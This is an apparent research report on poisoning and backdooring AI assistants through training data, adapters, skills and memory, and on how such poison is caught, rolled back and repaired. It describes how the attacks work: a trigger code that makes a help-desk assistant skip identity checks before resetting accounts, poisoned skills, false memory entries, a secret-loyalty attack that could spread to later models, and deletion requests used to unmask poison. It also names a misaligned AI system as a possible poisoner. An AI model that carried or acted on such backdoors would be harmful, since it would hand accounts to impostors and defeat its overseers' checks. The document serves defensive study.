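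Other parts of the design would hinder an attacker anyway. Diviner's evaluations rely on outcomes that engineers have reviewed, so false evidence would have to fool the engineers too. The agent cannot publish its own changes. It also cannot carry out repairs, so a poisoned skill could mislead an engineer but not shut down a service by itself. The system records which cases led to each change, which is part of the provenance that Chen and colleagues want for skills.

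The owner's review is probably the best defence against a bad sentence in a skill, because he sees only what has changed. But the owner might be the attacker, and a second approver would reduce that risk.

### The Monday pack at the gate

Suppose all four kinds of content in the Monday pack are poisoned. The training examples carry the product-code backdoor, and the adapter contains another backdoor. The password skill exempts urgent requests from the check, and the memory file gives a false address for the Lisbon office's remote-access server.

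| Step | What it could catch | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A new server address with no ticket or named person behind it | A change with a plausible but false reason |
| Validate | Common errors, and familiar kinds of backdoor in the adapter | A rare trigger or an unfamiliar attack |
| Authorise | The exemption for urgent requests, if the reviewer knows the identity policy | The pattern spread across the training examples |
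| Limit the scope | A laptop skill that tries to reset accounts | Misuse of access that the password skill needs |
| Release in stages | Frequent errors, before most staff encounter them | A trigger that the attacker saves for later |
| Monitor | A rise in resets without an identity check | Bad advice that nobody measures |

Limiting what the assistant can do can help even when every detector has failed. For example, the company could have ordinary software refuse any account reset that lacks a recorded identity check. The product code might still make the assistant attempt the reset, but it would fail. This works only for actions the company can describe in a firm rule, and the software must get its record of the check from somewhere other than the assistant.

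Releasing an update in stages, sometimes called a canary release, is good at revealing common faults. If a fault affects one ticket in 100, a pilot group that sends 200 tickets has an 87 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. For a fault that affects one ticket in 10,000, the chance is 2 per cent. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until the whole company has the update. Even then, the delay gives the company more time to find the poison by other means.

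### Reach and delay

Zhou and colleagues argue that how strictly an update is checked should depend on its blast radius, the damage it could do if it went wrong. A remembered fact about one software project needs little more than a narrow scope and a fresh check when the agent uses it. A change to the agent's tools or control software may need integration tests, held-out tasks and a reliable way to roll it back.

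The number of users matters for a similar reason, but it affects the costs of review in different ways. Extra review pays for itself if

*N* · *p* · *c* · *h* > *R* + *N* · *d* · *b*

where *N* is the number of users, *p* is the chance that the pack is poisoned, *c* is the chance that the review catches the poison, and *h* is the harm to each user if it doesn't. On the other side, *R* is the cost of the reviewers' time, *d* is the delay in days, and *b* is the daily benefit of the update to each user.

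Suppose a review costs $2,000, delays the pack by a day and catches half of all poisoned packs. In this example, one pack in 1,000 is poisoned, a poisoned pack would do $200 of harm per user, and the update is worth 5 cents per user per day. For a company with 2,000 employees, the review prevents $200 of expected harm and costs $2,100, including $100 for the delay. For a supplier whose pack reaches a million people, it prevents $100,000 of expected harm and costs $52,000. Attackers may also prefer the more widely used pack, which would raise the probability of poisoning, *p*, and strengthen the case for review.

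With more users, the cost of reviewers is spread over more people, but the total cost of delay grows. A supplier with many users should therefore spend more on reviewers, but not necessarily make customers wait longer. In this example, a day's delay isn't worthwhile for any number of users if the update is worth more than 10 cents per user per day, and a fix for a serious security flaw could easily be worth that much. A sensible gate would let the supplier send such a fix separately, as a small change that someone can read quickly, while the rest of the pack waits. Someone other than the fix's author should still have to approve it, since an attacker could also call a malicious change urgent.

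Strict checks can also be wrong most of the time. Nguyen and Tran tested an additional checker without letting it block anything. Of the 518 claims it would have blocked, it was right about two. If a person had needed 20 minutes to resolve each block, the 516 mistakes would have taken 172 hours. Nguyen and Tran kept the checker advisory. The figure comes from a single operator's system and isn't a typical error rate, but it is a good reason to run a new check silently before letting it hold up updates.

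### Forethought's proposal for the most powerful models

An AI company's own models can have much wider effects than any help-desk pack, especially if they help build later models. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an attacker who poisons training data to give a model a secret loyalty, such as a hidden aim of advancing one person's interests. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system. If the model later did most of the company's AI research, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors, which might eventually seize power. Forethought thinks such attacks could be catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

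It proposes three safeguards, which it calls Plan A. The company would prevent anyone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. It would audit each trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings. It would also keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, so nobody could add examples unnoticed. The company could filter poison out of the recorded data before training, or use the data to guide the audits afterwards.

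Plan B leaves out the record of training data, and Plan C consists only of audits. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are currently at Plan C.

Forethought suggests testing the safeguards with a contest between two research teams. The defenders first settle on their methods. The attackers then get more and more power, such as the ability to insert large amounts of data, practise against the defenders' filters or examine a half-trained model, until an attack succeeds. The attackers then keep their method unchanged while the defenders improve theirs. Forethought would put about 55 per cent of new research effort into Plan B, 40 per cent into Plan A and 5 per cent into Plan C. It considers Plan A the better long-term solution, but expects companies to be relying on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years.

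The proposal contains no experimental results, and Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. There seems to be little published criticism of the proposal, but earlier experiments raise doubts about each safeguard. Phantom Transfer's poisoned data got past a language model that had been told how the attack worked. A perfect record of the training data would include any poisoned examples along with the clean ones. Forethought guesses that behavioural tests alone could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That looks optimistic because Egler and colleagues' agent found so little by questioning alone, although a loyalty that was always active might be easier to notice.

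Forethought anticipates some of these problems, suggesting that companies keep the details of filters and audits from most staff and treat data created partway through training with extra caution. These measures make the proposal more convincing as a defence against insiders, who could otherwise practise evading the company's checks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data set) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training).

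These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An assistant that resets passwords probably isn't high-risk, since that category is meant for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

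If the help desk's assistant did fall under Article 15, the rule on data poisoning would clearly cover its 10,000 training examples. It is less clear whether the article's definitions cover the adapter, which is a pre-trained component, because a company that only attaches it isn't using it in training. Skills and memory files appear in neither definition. The general duty to resist outsiders could still cover them, and the word "include" suggests that the list of attacks is not exhaustive. But a supplier who poisons its own pack may not count as an unauthorised outsider.

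Article 15 has a separate rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This fits the help desk, where conversations shaped by one pack become material for the next. It might also cover an assistant that learns by writing notes to its memory, because the rule doesn't mention retraining. However, the rule addresses bias in feedback loops, whether or not anybody caused it deliberately.

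The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and security but doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and companies can't yet look up an acceptable attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and possible difficulties in applying them.

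### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system that looks much more like an admission gate. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency invites makers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe future changes in advance. The plan should explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, and should assess the change's likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the planned changes without a new application for each.

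According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the plan should specify whether changes happen automatically or manually, how often they happen, and whether they affect every device or only some sites. Makers should also keep test data separate, check that an update doesn't degrade anything it wasn't meant to change, validate its cybersecurity, monitor it in use, and set criteria for rollback. The cybersecurity check is the most directly relevant to attacks, while the others would also catch honest mistakes.

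The guidance is advisory, and a maker need not have a plan. But according to Healthcare Dive, changes made under an authorised plan must match it and stay within the device's intended use, so the plan binds a maker that relies on it. As of November 2024, the FDA had authorised such plans but no adaptive AI-enabled device, so this approach had been tried only on more controlled kinds of change.

The guidance is less clear about skills and memory. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA widened the guidance's title from machine learning to all AI-enabled software, so a plan could plausibly cover new written instructions for a medical assistant. But one of the four parts of the guidance's testing protocol is about retraining, which suggests that the FDA mainly had retrained models in mind.

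### Official advice on data

In May 2025, three US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The agencies advise organisations to verify data before taking it in, record its origins in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions or edits, and have each person sign the changes they make. They also call for fresh validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. For the help desk, that would mean testing every Monday. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review the guidance, so the guidance creates no legal duty.

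Vassilev and colleagues' terminology, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It gives regulators and companies a common vocabulary but does not list checks that an update must pass.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Training examples and adapters | Skills and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Examples covered, bought adapters arguable | Not named, but the general security duty may apply |
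| FDA change control plans | Optional, but changes must match an authorised plan | Covered in AI-enabled medical devices | Plausibly covered in the same devices |
| NIST terminology | Advice | Covered | Outside its definition of poisoning |
| Joint guidance from NSA and other agencies | Advice | Training data covered, with separate advice on models from suppliers | Data used in operation covered, which probably includes memory; skills unclear |

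A company can make some of this advice binding through its contracts. The agencies suggest that buyers require suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data. The help desk could extend this requirement to skills and memory files, and ask for advance notice of every change. It would still need to check updates itself before release, because a supplier could sign the certificate in good faith without knowing that its data was poisoned.

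## Can the effects of a poisoned pack be undone?

Many of the effects can be undone if the operator has kept earlier versions and knows what the system has produced since the poisoned pack arrived. Detaching an adapter or restoring an old model is fairly simple. The summaries, skills and training examples that the system has since derived from the poison are much harder to find, and they remain after the operator deletes the source. Methods for removing poison from a trained model without retraining it have been unreliable.

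Rollback also changes only the AI system. If the help desk's assistant has reset an account for an impostor, someone still has to lock the account and find out what the impostor did with it.

### Rollback for each kind of content

Suppose the help desk discovers in week 36 that the week 31 pack was poisoned. An adapter is the easiest part to remove because the company only has to detach it. If someone has merged it into the model, the company can subtract the adapter's update, *BA*, from the weights, provided it still has the exact adapter file. Rounding may leave tiny differences, so loading a saved copy of the base model is safer.

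A fine-tuned model has no separate part to remove, so the company has to return to the version from week 30 and lose the legitimate lessons the model has learned since. Returning to version 35 wouldn't remove the poisoning. If each week's training started from the previous week's model, version 35 was built on the poisoned one. If the company instead trained a fresh copy each week on its whole archive, that archive included the poisoned examples.

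A skill may exist in hundreds of copies, and the company must remove it from every machine that installed it, including laptops that are switched off. Taking a skill off a registry, as Vercel did after the skills.sh campaign, prevents new installations but leaves existing copies in place. Users also edit skills after adopting them, so a search for the original file's hash would miss the edited copies.

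Deleting a memory entry takes a moment, but by week 36 the assistant may have used it to write others.

### Why deleting the source is not enough

Suppose the poisoned entry gave a false address for the Lisbon office's remote-access server. The assistant has since copied the address into a summary for new staff, and an evolver has added it to the laptop skill. Deleting the original entry corrects neither copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that repair must address a chain of derivation, not a single place in storage. It cites SkillJack, in which most attacks persisted after the records were deleted.

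Copies of the poison can also multiply. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent does something harmful, nobody objects, and the agent saves the action to memory as a success. Delaying cleanup can therefore add more records that reinforce the poisoned behavior.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) offers a way to measure how far poison has spread. It looks at every later session in which the agent retrieves poison and sorts these sessions by where the poison came from: the original entries only (a share *PE*), other entries only (*PR*), or both (*PP*). The three shares add up to 1. If the operator deleted the original entries, the share of these sessions that would still retrieve poison is

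*PR* + *PP*

For example, if 60 of 100 such sessions drew only on the original entries, 25 on both original and other entries, and 15 only on other entries, deleting the originals would leave 40 sessions affected. The true number could be higher, because a search that no longer finds an original may return one of its copies instead.

Even deleting every copy may not restore the right answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent whose memory held the wrong name for a button in three forms: a raw observation, a statement derived from it and a short ready-made answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still didn't give the correct name, and with one method it repeated the wrong one. The study's own method corrected the answer by rerunning the affected steps and replacing the deleted entries with corrected ones. This is a single case that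 the method's developers chose to show, but it makes sense that deletion alone may not be enough. Someone at the help desk has to supply the real Lisbon address, because deleting the false one doesn't give the assistant the correct one.

### How well agents clean their own memory

In July 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues published *MemSecBench*, which contains the most detailed measurements of memory repair. They wrote 310 cases in which harmful content reaches an agent during ordinary work. To illustrate, they describe a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account.

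They ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Once the poison was in memory, they asked the agent to repair its memory, using a general request that didn't identify the bad entry. The table shows the average results. The last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison removed, harmless memories kept | 56.1% |
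| Poison removed, some harmless memories lost | 30.2% |
| Poison left, harmless memories kept | 6.4% |
| Poison left, some harmless memories lost | 7.3% |

Agents removed the poison in 86.3 per cent of cases, and their usual mistake was to delete too much. Losing even one required memory counted as a failure. That standard is strict, but a single lost memory can matter a great deal if it is the rule about checking identity.

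The results depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent program. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, an agent running in OpenClaw repaired its memory properly in 93 per cent of cases, while one running in Hermes did so in 24 per cent. A company therefore has to test its own setup. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and their automated judge agreed with human reviewers about 91 per cent of the time, but neither limitation could plausibly explain such a large gap.

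The repairs also began right after the poison entered memory, before later sessions could build on it. The help desk would probably be in a worse position in week 36.

Repair is easier when each entry's source is recorded, because the operator can then remove everything from a bad source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, describes tests in which these records helped more than anything else. Scanning entries for suspicious content scored 0.036 on the recovery measure, close to doing nothing, because the scanner looked for injected commands and leaked secrets rather than plausible false facts. When a harmful instruction sat inside a genuine memory from a trusted source, every automatic method that tried to spare good memories failed completely. The paper's tool sets such entries aside for a person to read. The tool's developers also wrote the test, so the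 ranking of methods needs independent confirmation.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes weakening harmful memories instead of deleting them, and reports a good balance between security and usefulness. Weakening might reduce the loss of harmless memories that Chen, Xie and colleagues observed, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same cases.

### Removing poison from a trained model

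Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and links its growing importance to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. The use of unlearning to remove poison is more recent.

The simplest method continues training on clean examples and hopes that the model forgets the rest. Another reverses the corrections that the poisoned examples caused:

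*θ*ₙₑ𝓌 = *θ* + *α* · ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *θ*)

This is the ordinary training step with a plus sign instead of a minus, so it makes the model worse at reproducing the poisoned answer *y*. Other methods combine the two, retrain only the last layers, or shrink the weights that matter most to the unwanted examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5 per cent of the examples were poisoned.

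One of their attacks was meant to lower the image classifier's accuracy on everything. The table shows the results for the largest dose, 1,250 poisoned pictures.

| Treatment | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continued training on clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" model with a "teacher" | 84.2% |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
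| Reversing the corrections | 10.0% |
| Retraining the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

Guessing among ten kinds of picture would be right 10 per cent of the time. Continued training recovered 17 of the 20 points lost, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The paper also describes SCRUB as completely failing against this type of poison, but its figures show a gain of almost 15 points.

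Hidden behaviour was harder to remove. A trigger word made the poisoned GPT-2 give the attacker's chosen verdict on a film, and no method fully removed this backdoor. Continued training on clean data usually left targeted attacks in place while keeping ordinary accuracy high, so a company that measured only accuracy would think the repair had worked. Some methods worked in one setting but not another. For instance, reversing the corrections reduced a targeted attack on the image classifier but gave no similar improvement on GPT-2.

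The usual test of unlearning can also mislead. It asks whether an outsider could tell that an example had been in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test, in which they add known random noise *ξ* to some training pictures and later calculate

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*ε*‖*g*‖)

Here *g* measures how the model's loss changes as the picture changes, and *ε* is the size of the noise. For noise the model never trained on, *I* averages about zero. Every unlearning method left a measurable trace of the noise in the image classifier.

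The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so a small budget isn't enough to move them back. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. The second reason fits the help desk's product-code backdoor, since clean tickets never contain the code. The researchers checked both explanations only on much simpler models. However, Souly and colleagues did see backdoors fade during long clean training.

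Later evidence is mixed. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the owner had identified the poison, found that success varied greatly with the attack and its setting. One method no longer preserved an image classifier's accuracy when the number of poisoned examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) address the more realistic case in which investigators have found only some of the poison. They improved SSD, one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. They also cite a finding that full retraining fails in this case, because the new model learns the same backdoor from the undetected poison.

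Unlearning isn't worth the risk for the help desk. If fine-tuning on a weekly pack takes five hours, a method that used a tenth of the computation would save four and a half hours. A company that had spent months pretraining a model would have much more reason to try unlearning.

### Which examples to keep when retraining

Once the company decides to retrain, it must choose which old examples to reuse. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) studies this choice after a policy change makes previously correct training answers wrong. It compares four responses, using adapters for Qwen3-14B, an open model.

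| Response | Different training answers | Outdated answers among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old answers | 80 | 32 | Refused |
| Keep them and add corrections | 128 | 32 | Refused |
| Replace everything and retrain | 80 | 0 | Admitted |
| Replace only the affected answers and retrain | 80 | 0 | Admitted |

The decisions follow automatically from a rule against outdated answers, so they don't show that the admitted adapters behave better. The adapter with the old answers and the fully rebuilt one produced identical plans on all 80 test inputs, even though their training had conflicted on 32 cases. The company therefore could not tell from the test outputs which adapter it had. The test prompts did not mention the policy.

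To find the affected answers, Salas followed lineage, the recorded links between each answer and the rules and facts it depended on. In a separate simulation with six policy changes, 40 answers needed replacing. Using lineage, he identified 56 answers, including all 40. Replacing every answer connected with the amended documents would have meant replacing 120. But when he removed one essential link for each change, he found only 34. The six resulting packages still passed their integrity checks, but a second check, which compared every retained answer with the current policy, rejected all six.

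Salas's reasoning is convincing regardless of the exact numbers. A record with a missing link looks the same as a complete record of a simpler history, so no one can confirm from the record alone that it is complete. The numbers come from a small artificial test that Salas built and tuned, and he did not measure what either approach would cost.

Two of these lessons apply to poisoning. Adding corrections leaves the bad examples in place, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can even help a model learn a backdoor. The company should also recheck every example it keeps, including those with no recorded connection to the attacker.

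The second check is much weaker against poison, however, because the company doesn't know what to look for, as it does after a policy change. A reviewer who knows the identity policy could reject a ticket that skips the identity check, but would pass data like Phantom Transfer's, in which no single answer is wrong. An attacker may also have falsified the records. Replacing only the affected examples therefore makes sense when the company can trace the poison to one supplier or employee and discard everything from that source. Otherwise, it should rebuild from sources it trusts, even if that means losing many good examples.

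### The order of repair at the help desk

The company should first stop all updates, including new packs, automatic skill updates and the assistant's own memory notes. Otherwise the restored assistant could take in the same poison again the following Monday. Filtering updates is a poor substitute for stopping them during an emergency. Promptfoo's catalogue entry *Lifecycle poisoning of reusable agent skills* summarises an experiment in which systems without continuous checks accepted every malicious skill update. Systems with checks missed 7.5 per cent of malicious updates and had a false-positive rate of 37 per cent. According to the catalogue, nobody has independently verified these results. While updates are off, the company should also suspend account resets and save a copy of the memory and logs, which investigators will need.

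Next, the company restores the week 30 version of all four kinds of content together, since mixing old and new parts could be dangerous. If a later pack fixed a security flaw, someone should read that fix and apply it separately. Lin and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to recover without snapshots and a history of changes, so the company must have prepared for this step long before week 36.

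Staff then trace what the assistant and the evolver derived from the poisoned pack: memory entries, revised skills, and answered tickets that became training examples in packs 32 to 36. Where the records have gaps, staff should treat anything the system wrote after week 31 as suspect.

The company should rebuild only after the tracing is finished, because rebuilding earlier could put the poison back. It retrains on the examples that have passed review, runs the evolver again on clean trajectories, and replaces deleted facts with confirmed ones.

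Retesting is easier than the original test if investigators have found the trigger. If the rebuilt assistant handles 100 varied tickets containing the product code without skipping an identity check, the backdoor's success rate is probably below 3 per cent. The company should also try similar codes and confirm that the assistant still has its harmless memories.

It also needs to repeat its general tests, because a deletion can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples and others that mask their effect, then asks for the masking examples to be deleted. At the help desk, the deletion request could look like an employee's ordinary request to remove old tickets. A model retrained after such a request should go through the whole admission gate again before updates resume.
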